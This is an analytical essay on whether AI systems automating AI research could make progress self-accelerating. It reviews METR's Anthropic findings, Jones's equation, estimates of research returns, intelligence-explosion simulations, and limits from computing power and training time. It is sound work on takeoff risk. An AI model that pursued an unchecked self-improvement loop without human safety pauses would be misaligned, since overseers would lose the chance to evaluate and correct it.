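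The sevenfold figure isn't comparable with METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, because a point of loss and a point on a benchmark index are different units. Loss doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark questions, but it responds to everything that goes into training. More chips, better methods or a larger proportion of code in the training text would all reduce loss on code, whether or not AI contributed to those changes. OpenAI says in its post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but that doesn't establish what caused the recent fall in loss.

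In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI development, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Although AI wrote most of the company's production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

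A few weeks later, in the interview that Faridi reported, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Things may have changed in between, but both statements could also have been true at once. If discoveries are getting harder, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace, and AI would then be a major source of gains that come no faster than before. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term in its loose sense, which doesn't imply acceleration.

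### Other explanations for faster progress

The obvious alternative to AI as an explanation for an acceleration is more computing power. But computing power was already growing quickly before October 2025, so it would be an explanation only if its own growth sped up. METR is confident that the growth of Anthropic's training compute did not speed up. The number of chips available for experiments could still have grown faster, because a company can give its researchers more chips by taking them from safety work or customers, without changing the total. The check that Anthropic dropped would have provided some evidence about this.

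Cotra says the number of researchers has kept growing at about its old rate, which would also rule out hiring as a cause of the change.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. Once researchers discover that a new kind of training works, they can improve models quickly for a while, with or without help from AI. METR itself suggests that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration.

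The benchmarks could mislead in either direction. If developers train more on tasks like the ones in the tests, scores rise faster than general ability. If models already get nearly everything right, as they increasingly do on Anthropic's benchmarks, scores have little room to rise and the index becomes a poor guide to the pace. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that needs judgement, its staff judged none of the designs useful. So the doubling at Anthropic may be real for work with a clear right answer, while the increase may be much smaller for the rest of research.

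Another problem is that industry-wide revenue growth can speed up even when no company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total would have sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's growth did.

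A company could separate most of these explanations. It could use its best training recipe from each quarter since 2024 to train a small model on the same chips, then test the models on new questions. Differences between them would come from better methods, since the computing power would be equal and nobody could have tuned a model to the questions. This test would miss methods that only help very large models. To find out how much of the improvement AI had caused, the company could randomly assign teams to use either its newest model or last year's for a few months, with the same chips per team, and compare what they discover. A company racing its competitors is unlikely to do this, because it would slow down half its researchers.

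An easier test would compare different parts of model development. If AI is the cause, progress should have sped up most in the parts where AI does most of the work, and it should have sped up again whenever staff got a stronger internal model. METR's public report does not break progress down this way. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which come closest to the comparison of training recipes, are among the evidence it removed.

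## When the feedback loop would sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace may not increase further. Better AI speeds up research, but research uses up the easier discoveries and leaves the harder ones. Premise 3 is true only if better AI speeds up research more than the rising difficulty slows it down.

### Jones's equation

Economists have a standard way to compare these two effects. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of ideas, which helps explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady in the 20th century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Ord and others now apply it to AI:

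$$\dot A = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

A is algorithmic efficiency, and the dot means its rate of increase, for instance per month. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much (2^0.6), because some of them try the same things or get in each other's way.

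The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta\,\frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples. A company can make up for this by hiring. Doubling L multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ, and each doubling of A multiplies the bottom by 2^β. So after one doubling of research labour, efficiency can double λ/β times before the growth rate falls back to its original level. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r.

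### What changes when AI does the research

Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. If better algorithms make the AI twice as cheap to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so L is proportional to A. Putting that into the equation gives

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \text{constant}\times\frac{A^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = \text{constant}\times A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress speeds up without outside help. If they are equal, growth is exponential, at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining exactly when r = λ/β is greater than 1.

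Ord derives the same condition but uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is the total power of A in Jones's equation once AI supplies the labour. Both versions of r exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values generally differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.2, for example, λ/β is 3 and Ord's r is 1.4, so an estimate of one can't be used in an equation meant for the other.

Ord also points out that A measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but doesn't include increases in the AI's intelligence. The AI could also work on raising its own intelligence, so the model is something of a lower bound.

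### A worked example

Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.5, so r is 1.2, and let the first doubling of efficiency take four months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. The second takes 3.7 months, the third 3.5 and the tenth 2.1. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, even infinitely many of them have a finite sum:

$$\frac{4}{1-0.933} \approx 60 \text{ months}$$

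In the model, efficiency therefore reaches infinity after about five years. In reality, some limit would stop this growth earlier, such as the minimum time it takes to build each new generation of AI.

Swapping the values makes λ 0.5, β 0.6 and r about 0.83. Each doubling then takes 7% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes 7.5 months. Efficiency still rises forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The table compares the total number of doublings in the two cases with the total under steady exponential growth.

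| r | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 9.0 |

After four years, efficiency has risen about 12-million-fold in the top row and 500-fold in the bottom row. After one year, the rows are too close to tell apart with today's measurements, so a loop that will explode and one that will fade can look the same for a long time.

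A fading loop can also produce large gains quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example with r at 0.7, no duplicated effort and a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, yet the AI improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

### Estimates of r

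Researchers can estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2. Forethought collects estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 |
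| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logical constraints) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson rely mainly on image recognition, the closest of these to modern AI research. Training efficiency in image recognition doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI's 90% range for r in this field is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best data are consistent with a value below 1. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from comparing a 28% yearly improvement in the median type of algorithm with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

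Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these data leave out. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools, might raise r by a factor of up to two. New capabilities might do the same, since the data only measure how much computing power a system needs to reach an old level of performance. With both adjustments, their best guess for r is 1 to 4. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, because growing computing power may have caused part of the historical progress.

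Another weakness is that Epoch AI measured research effort by counting researchers. If a field doubled in size by attracting beginners, its effort less than doubled, and the true r would be higher than the estimate. The true r would be lower if researchers had better tools every year, because effort would have grown faster than the headcount.

An r well above 1 would not be unusual for a technology. Davidson earlier estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips, though Eth and Davidson think these figures may be somewhat too high. But the range for AI, 0.5 to 2, falls on both sides of the threshold of 1, and the adjustments that produced it are larger than the distance from either end to 1, so the historical evidence doesn't establish whether AI research is above or below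 the threshold.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the same figure for image recognition and adjust it one step at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
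| No growth in chips for experiments | 3 |
| No larger machines to find new methods for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

This estimate of r is close enough to 1 that a small change in one step matters. The factor of 2 in the first adjustment is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would have made r almost exactly 1, and using 2.5 would have made it about 1.5. To allow for this kind of uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that it is above 1.

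### Simulating the loop

How fast progress will be and how long it will last depend on more than whether r is above 1. To estimate both, Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the number of chips fixed and vary three main quantities.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
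|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of progress in methods | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is the jump in pace when the AI systems take over. The company now has 900 times as much research labour, but Davidson and Houlden assume that only half of progress comes from labour and the other half from the chips used for experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast therefore makes research 30^0.5, or about 5.5, times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less because they duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.6, it makes research 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or about 2.8, times as fast. Together these make research about 15 times as fast. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a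 lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easy discoveries by then.

The distance to the limits is the most speculative of the three. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs roughly 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Matching the brain would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient. They expect further gains because an AI could study better material than people do, for longer, and without the physical constraints of a brain. They estimate a total gain of between 10^6-fold and 10^16-fold. By comparison, the largest historical gain they cite is about 100-fold in three years.

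The simulation advances one doubling at a time. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI software has recently doubled every three months, on a measure that counts a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. If D is the time one doubling takes, the next takes

$$D_{\text{next}} = D\times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

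p measures how strongly extra labour affects the pace of progress. It is λ multiplied by labour's share of progress, so its median is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. With r at 1.2, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before. The figure was 93% in the earlier example because labour was the only input. Each doubling also lowers r by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero at the limit and progress stops.

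Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing values at random from the ranges. They measure progress in years at the recent overall pace. Half of that pace came from more chips, and the simulation adds none, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of better methods.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
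| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Most of the speed can come from the initial jump, so the 57% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. With every quantity at its median, r falls below 1 after about seven doublings, and by then the pace is only about 15% higher than at the start. The company still makes three years of progress in about ten months, because it began at eight times the old pace. If r had stayed at exactly 1, with no acceleration, the same progress would have taken nine months.

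Ten years of progress in one year is a better sign of a strong feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden say progress that fast requires both a distant limit and returns that stay high until AI gets near that limit. So someone who rejects their estimates of r has a good reason to doubt the 18%, but less reason to doubt the 57%.

They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. It assumes that nobody pauses the research to check safety or understand the results, and that each doubling of effective computing power keeps adding as much capability as it has in recent years. It also treats capability as a single number. It assumes that the company gets no new chips, which is conservative. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress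 rises to 32%, partly because that version starts earlier, when r is higher and the limit is further away.

### A threshold for partly automated research

The condition r > 1 applies once AI supplies all the research labour. Today people and AI work together, and for this case Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% more research effort leads to 0.8% better algorithms, the elasticity is 0.8.

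The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Here the loop runs from research effort to algorithmic efficiency, to AI capability, and back to research effort. If the three elasticities were 0.8, 1.5 and 0.5, their product would be 0.6. A 1% improvement would then lead to a further 0.6%, then another 0.36%, and so on until the effect died away. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product is above 1.

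Cunningham and colleagues use rough data to estimate two of the three elasticities. They take the returns to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and find that gaining one point takes about 15% more computing power or algorithms about 15% better.

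The missing elasticity is the effect of capability on research, and the other two determine how large it has to be for the loop to sustain itself. If one more point of capability makes research 15% more productive, the extra research will in time make algorithms 15% better, which is enough to gain the next point and continue the loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

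Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4, each point raised productivity by about 9%. This gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, meaning each point of capability contributed a little over half of the next.

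### How firm the 9% is

The estimate could easily be too high, because people tend to overstate how much AI helps them. Labour is also only part of research. If research speed scales with labour to the power 0.55, as Greenblatt estimated, a fourfold gain in labour makes research only 2.1 times as fast, or about 5% per point.

On the other hand, 9% is an average over 16 points, while the threshold concerns the next point. If the first ten points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last six took them from 1.5 to 4, each early point raised productivity by about 4% and each recent one by about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. Among other evidence, they cite a test of decisions in AI research, in which Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

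The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one estimate they list, covering all stages of training, is a tenfold gain. With the same growth in research inputs, r would then be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7%, which is below 9%. If research inputs are growing much faster than the calculation assumes, however, r is lower and the threshold is higher. This is possible, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

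The conclusion that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself is only a best guess. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and they leave out a slower loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips.

They also explain why crossing the threshold might bring only a spurt of progress. As in Amdahl's law, the part that AI can't improve limits the overall gain. If that part takes half of the computing power in a training run, overall efficiency can at most double, and the feedback could start well above the threshold but fall close to zero as efficiency nears that limit.

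METR found something similar when it spent more and more on AI agents working on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer. This is a problem for the simple model, which treats doubling the number of AI copies as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. If the extra copies mostly find the same improvements, λ is much lower for AI than for people, and so is r.

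### What METR's finding adds

Seven weeks after that calculation appeared, METR published its assessment of Anthropic and estimated that capability was growing 1.9 times as fast as before. This does not show that the loop is stronger than Cunningham and colleagues thought, because METR measured how fast capability was growing, while their threshold concerns how much each point of capability adds to research.

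A loop below the threshold can still double the pace. If every improvement leads to half as much further improvement, the total effect is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to 2. As long as the company keeps adding researchers and chips at the old rate, its models will eventually improve twice as fast as they would without the loop, and the pace will then stop rising. In general, a loop of strength s multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − s):

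| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 (from the 9% estimate) | 2.3 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

METR's figure of 1.9 would correspond to a strength of about 0.47. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the strength would be about 0.42. Both are a little below the 0.56 that follows from the 9% estimate, so METR's finding fits that estimate quite well and can be explained without a feedback loop above the threshold.

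A pace of 1.9 doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop either. The formula gives the pace after the loop has taken full effect, and Anthropic's acceleration is only about a year old. A loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through 1.9 as it accelerated. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a separate model, in which the outcome depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of the research. More chips or more people can produce fast progress while the loop is weak, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first be too slow to notice.

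According to Cotra, Anthropic staff have informally reported larger gains, of about 12 times. If that figure replaced the fourfold one and nothing else changed, each point would be worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. But the staff who reported it had newer models, which should be more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so each point would be worth less than that. And if research needs labour and chips equally, as Cotra assumes, the 17% would fall to about 8%.

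Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is more relevant to premise 3 than the 1.9 figure is, because a bottleneck would weaken the loop. But Anthropic removed the details from the public version, and a bottleneck may not be obvious until research is fast enough to reach it. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year applies only if the acceleration compounds.

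METR studied one company, but the threshold might be easier to reach for the industry as a whole. In Burtsev's model, companies learn from each other's publications and products and hire each other's staff. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement leads to 0.6 times as much further improvement at the company that made it and 0.5 times as much at its rival. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1, but the two together could, because their combined figure is 1.1.

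A longer record would help tell the possibilities apart. If the loop is at 0.5 and stays there, Anthropic's pace should level off at about twice the old one. If the pace keeps rising, the loop may have crossed the threshold, or it may still be below it but getting stronger as AI takes over more of the work. Going from 0.5 to 0.75, for example, would double the pace again. Separating these cases would take repeated measurements of how much each new model adds to research and how much harder the remaining discoveries have become.

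## Limits from computing power, experiments and time

A company can copy an automated AI researcher in seconds, but it can't get more chips that quickly, and training a large model takes months however many researchers there are. Sceptics therefore doubt that AI could keep speeding up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. Automated researchers might run short of computing power for experiments, or find only methods that need ever larger training runs. They might spend most of their time waiting for the next model, or improve some parts of AI development and get stuck on the rest.

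### A thousand times as many researchers on the same chips

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month. It replaces its staff with AI systems that do the work of a million researchers, but buys no more chips. It now has the labour of 1,000 researchers for each experiment, which it can use to choose experiments more carefully, look for bugs beforehand and study every result in depth. If this makes up for not having more chips, labour and chips are substitutes. They are complements if the only way to learn whether an idea works is to try it, because most of the added labour would then be idle until chips were free.

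The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If K is the number of chips and L the amount of labour, and both matter equally at the start, a standard formula for total research effort is

$$F = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

(At σ = 1 this becomes √K × √L.) The table shows how much research effort grows if labour grows and the number of chips stays fixed.

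| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | about 250,000 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

With σ at 0.5, research effort can at most double, no matter how many AI researchers the company adds. Davidson and Houlden's simulation corresponds to the middle row. It assumes an eightfold initial jump, which could not happen in the bottom row.

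The ceiling can still be high when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.9, the formula puts it at 512 times the original effort. With complements, adding labour alone can't increase research effort without limit, but a company could get an enormous speed-up before it reached the ceiling. The rows also differ much less at ten times the labour than at a thousand, so a company's experience with modest amounts of AI help is a poor guide to what a million AI researchers could do.

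### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the condition for explosive growth in each case. If labour and chips are substitutes, r has to be above 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1 and 1% more labour adds only 0.5% to research effort, r has to be above 2. If labour and chips are complements, ideas have to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

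Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to staff. If computing power per employee rises by more than 1% for each 1% fall in this relative price, firms are replacing labour with computing fairly easily. They found a rise of 2.58%, so their estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes computing power and labour strong substitutes.

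They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models rather than computing power as such. Those experiments become more expensive as the models grow. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements. So the same data suggest that chips either hardly limit research or limit it completely, depending on which model is right.

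The data are also weak, with only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every firm and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction wouldn't matter if the true fraction stayed constant. If it changed a lot, they say, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of large experiments a firm could run never changed. The first estimate fell to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when they calculated chip prices another way. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

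Some newer models also leave the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour and leaves shortages of computing power to future research.

### Whether better methods make experiments cheaper

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought reply with an argument that doesn't depend on σ. As the loop improves efficiency, each experiment needs less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips would support more and more experiments. For example, if researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

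In a footnote, Whitfill and Wu explain why a more efficient training method might not let a company run more full-size experiments. Suppose the company's largest training run uses 10,000 chips and another 30,000 are available for research, enough for three full-size experiments. If a new method doubles efficiency, the company can run six experiments on models as good as its old best one. But it will also use the method to train its next model on 10,000 chips. A full-size experiment for that model will also take 10,000 chips, so the company can still run only three.

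Both arguments are correct, but they differ on how large experiments have to be. Eth and Davidson think small ones will often be enough. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough, the company in the example can run 3,000 of them instead of three. Chan and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence in October 2026, also think better extrapolation from small experiments is plausible, but warn that such experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

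Extrapolation helps the loop less than one would expect from the number 3,000. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed factor of 1,000 leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. It speeds up research only once. To escape the limit permanently, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, learning as much from a ten-thousandth of a full training run, then from a hundred-thousandth, and so on.

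Eth and Davidson also list kinds of research that need few large experiments, such as improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They suggest that with enough AI labour, the field might even move away from machine learning towards systems that AI researchers design explicitly. They concede that research using these workarounds may be slower than research with plenty of chips. That seems right, since companies would have less reason to spend so much on experiments now if the alternatives were equally good.

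### Methods that work best on large training runs

Computing power may also have contributed to past progress in a way that the usual measurements don't show. Researchers often quote an estimate that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods produced that gain.

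Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped, so the measured gain from all of them together was 7.9-fold over older networks, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

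They found most of the rest by training models of several sizes. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to transformers reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more text reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. The smaller improvements, which help about equally at every size, brought the total reduction to a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose effects depend on size account for 88% of that total.

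A method's efficiency gain depends on the size of the training run. For runs of 10^16 operations, which are tiny by today's standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold. Chips improve by more than that in ten years if they follow Moore's law, the old trend of computing power doubling every two years.

Efficiency can appear to rise even when nobody discovers anything. Suppose a company trains a larger transformer every year with the same method, which is twice as efficient as a plain transformer at every size. Its advantage over a plain transformer stays at a factor of two, but its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens as the company adds chips.

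This matters for premise 3 because any efficiency growth that came from adding chips makes estimates of r too high for a fixed stock of chips. It also affects the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, a 15% gain in research productivity for each point of capability. Their calculation assumes that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of 2.5-fold annual growth for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. With the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would rise to about 18% at the 2.5-fold rate and about 40% at the 1.5-fold rate.

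### What happens if the chips stop growing

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how a loop could stall. Let T be the computing power used in training and A the quality of the available methods, and suppose capability is

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more, because the better methods only help in larger training runs. If the company then doubles T to 200, capability rises to 40,000. In this model, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could keep inventing better methods forever without producing a better AI.

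Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on energy, chip supply or regulation could slow progress in methods as well as in hardware. Such limits already exist. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

One reply is that researchers found methods for large training runs because they were planning large training runs. While computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year, researchers had little reason to look for methods that work especially well on a fixed budget. Automated AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look, and might find ways to get more from small runs, as university laboratories do now. Cunningham and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and it would let rapid progress continue without more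 chips. Eth and Davidson are less optimistic. They suspect that each increase in computing power gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, and that returns would diminish much faster without further increases.

A company whose supply of chips stopped growing would still train very large models, where methods like the transformer already give their full benefit, so its progress wouldn't fall back to the slow rate seen in small models. But it would lose the automatic gain from making models larger, and perhaps the chance to discover methods that only work at sizes nobody has reached.

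The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the large models of 2023, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. It also depends heavily on how well the LSTMs were set up. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning, which have mattered a great deal since.

The study has evidence for both sides of the argument about small experiments. It suggests that a method's value may not be obvious until someone tries it on a large model, which counts against Eth and Davidson's reply. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage in very small models by training several sizes and comparing the slopes. AI researchers could do the same with every new idea.

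### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter loops

In the worked example with r at 1.2, efficiency reached infinity after about five years. The equation treats progress as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the researchers better. In practice, a company first has to train a new model that incorporates the discovery, and Chan and colleagues note that the training run can take three months or more. Ord calls how long one turn of the loop takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity within a finite period.

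Ord borrows an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years. AI researchers who run on those computers now think twice as fast, so they achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4\text{ years}$$

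Suppose every turn of the loop takes two years, perhaps because nobody can build new machines faster. Suppose also, generously, that each generation adds the square of its current ability, so that 1 becomes 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 4 = 6, then 6 + 36 = 42.

| Time | Loop that halves in length, ability doubles each turn | Loop of two years, ability grows by its square |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
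| 3 years | 4 | 2 |
| 3½ years | 8 | 2 |
| 4 years | infinite | 6 |
| 6 years | | 42 |
| 8 years | | 1,806 |
| 10 years | | 3,263,442 |

The second loop's ability grows much faster than exponentially. Its five turns multiply ability by 2, 3, 7, 43 and 1,807, while exponential growth would multiply it by the same number each turn. But the loop completes only those five turns in ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so its ability never becomes infinite.

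Ord proves that this holds in general. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. A loop that adds one unit per generation can reach infinity if its generations shorten quickly enough. It isn't enough for the times to approach zero. If the nth generation takes 2/n years, the generations take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, but the total time still grows without limit.

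Generation times probably can't shrink towards zero. Ord points out that an AI can improve the software around a model in seconds, but that a better main training run takes months and a successor to today's chip-printing machines might take decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements unless the slow loops also continued. For example, Cursor updates its coding model's weights every five hours, but this fast loop depends on slower ones.

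If there is a minimum time per generation, the pattern of growth depends on how much each generation improves on the last. If every model is three times as good as its predecessor, the growth rate rises while the loop is getting shorter, then levels off into steady exponential growth until progress nears some final ceiling. Ord finds this quite plausible, and it would satisfy premise 3 for a while. For the growth rate to keep rising once the loop had reached its minimum length, the improvement multiple would have to increase with each generation.

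### Shortening the training run

Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. Suppose training takes two months and new methods make it 30 times as efficient. The company could cut the next run to a third of the time, about 20 days, and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. If it could repeat this forever, the runs would take 60 days, 20 days, about a week, and so on, for a total of only 90 days.

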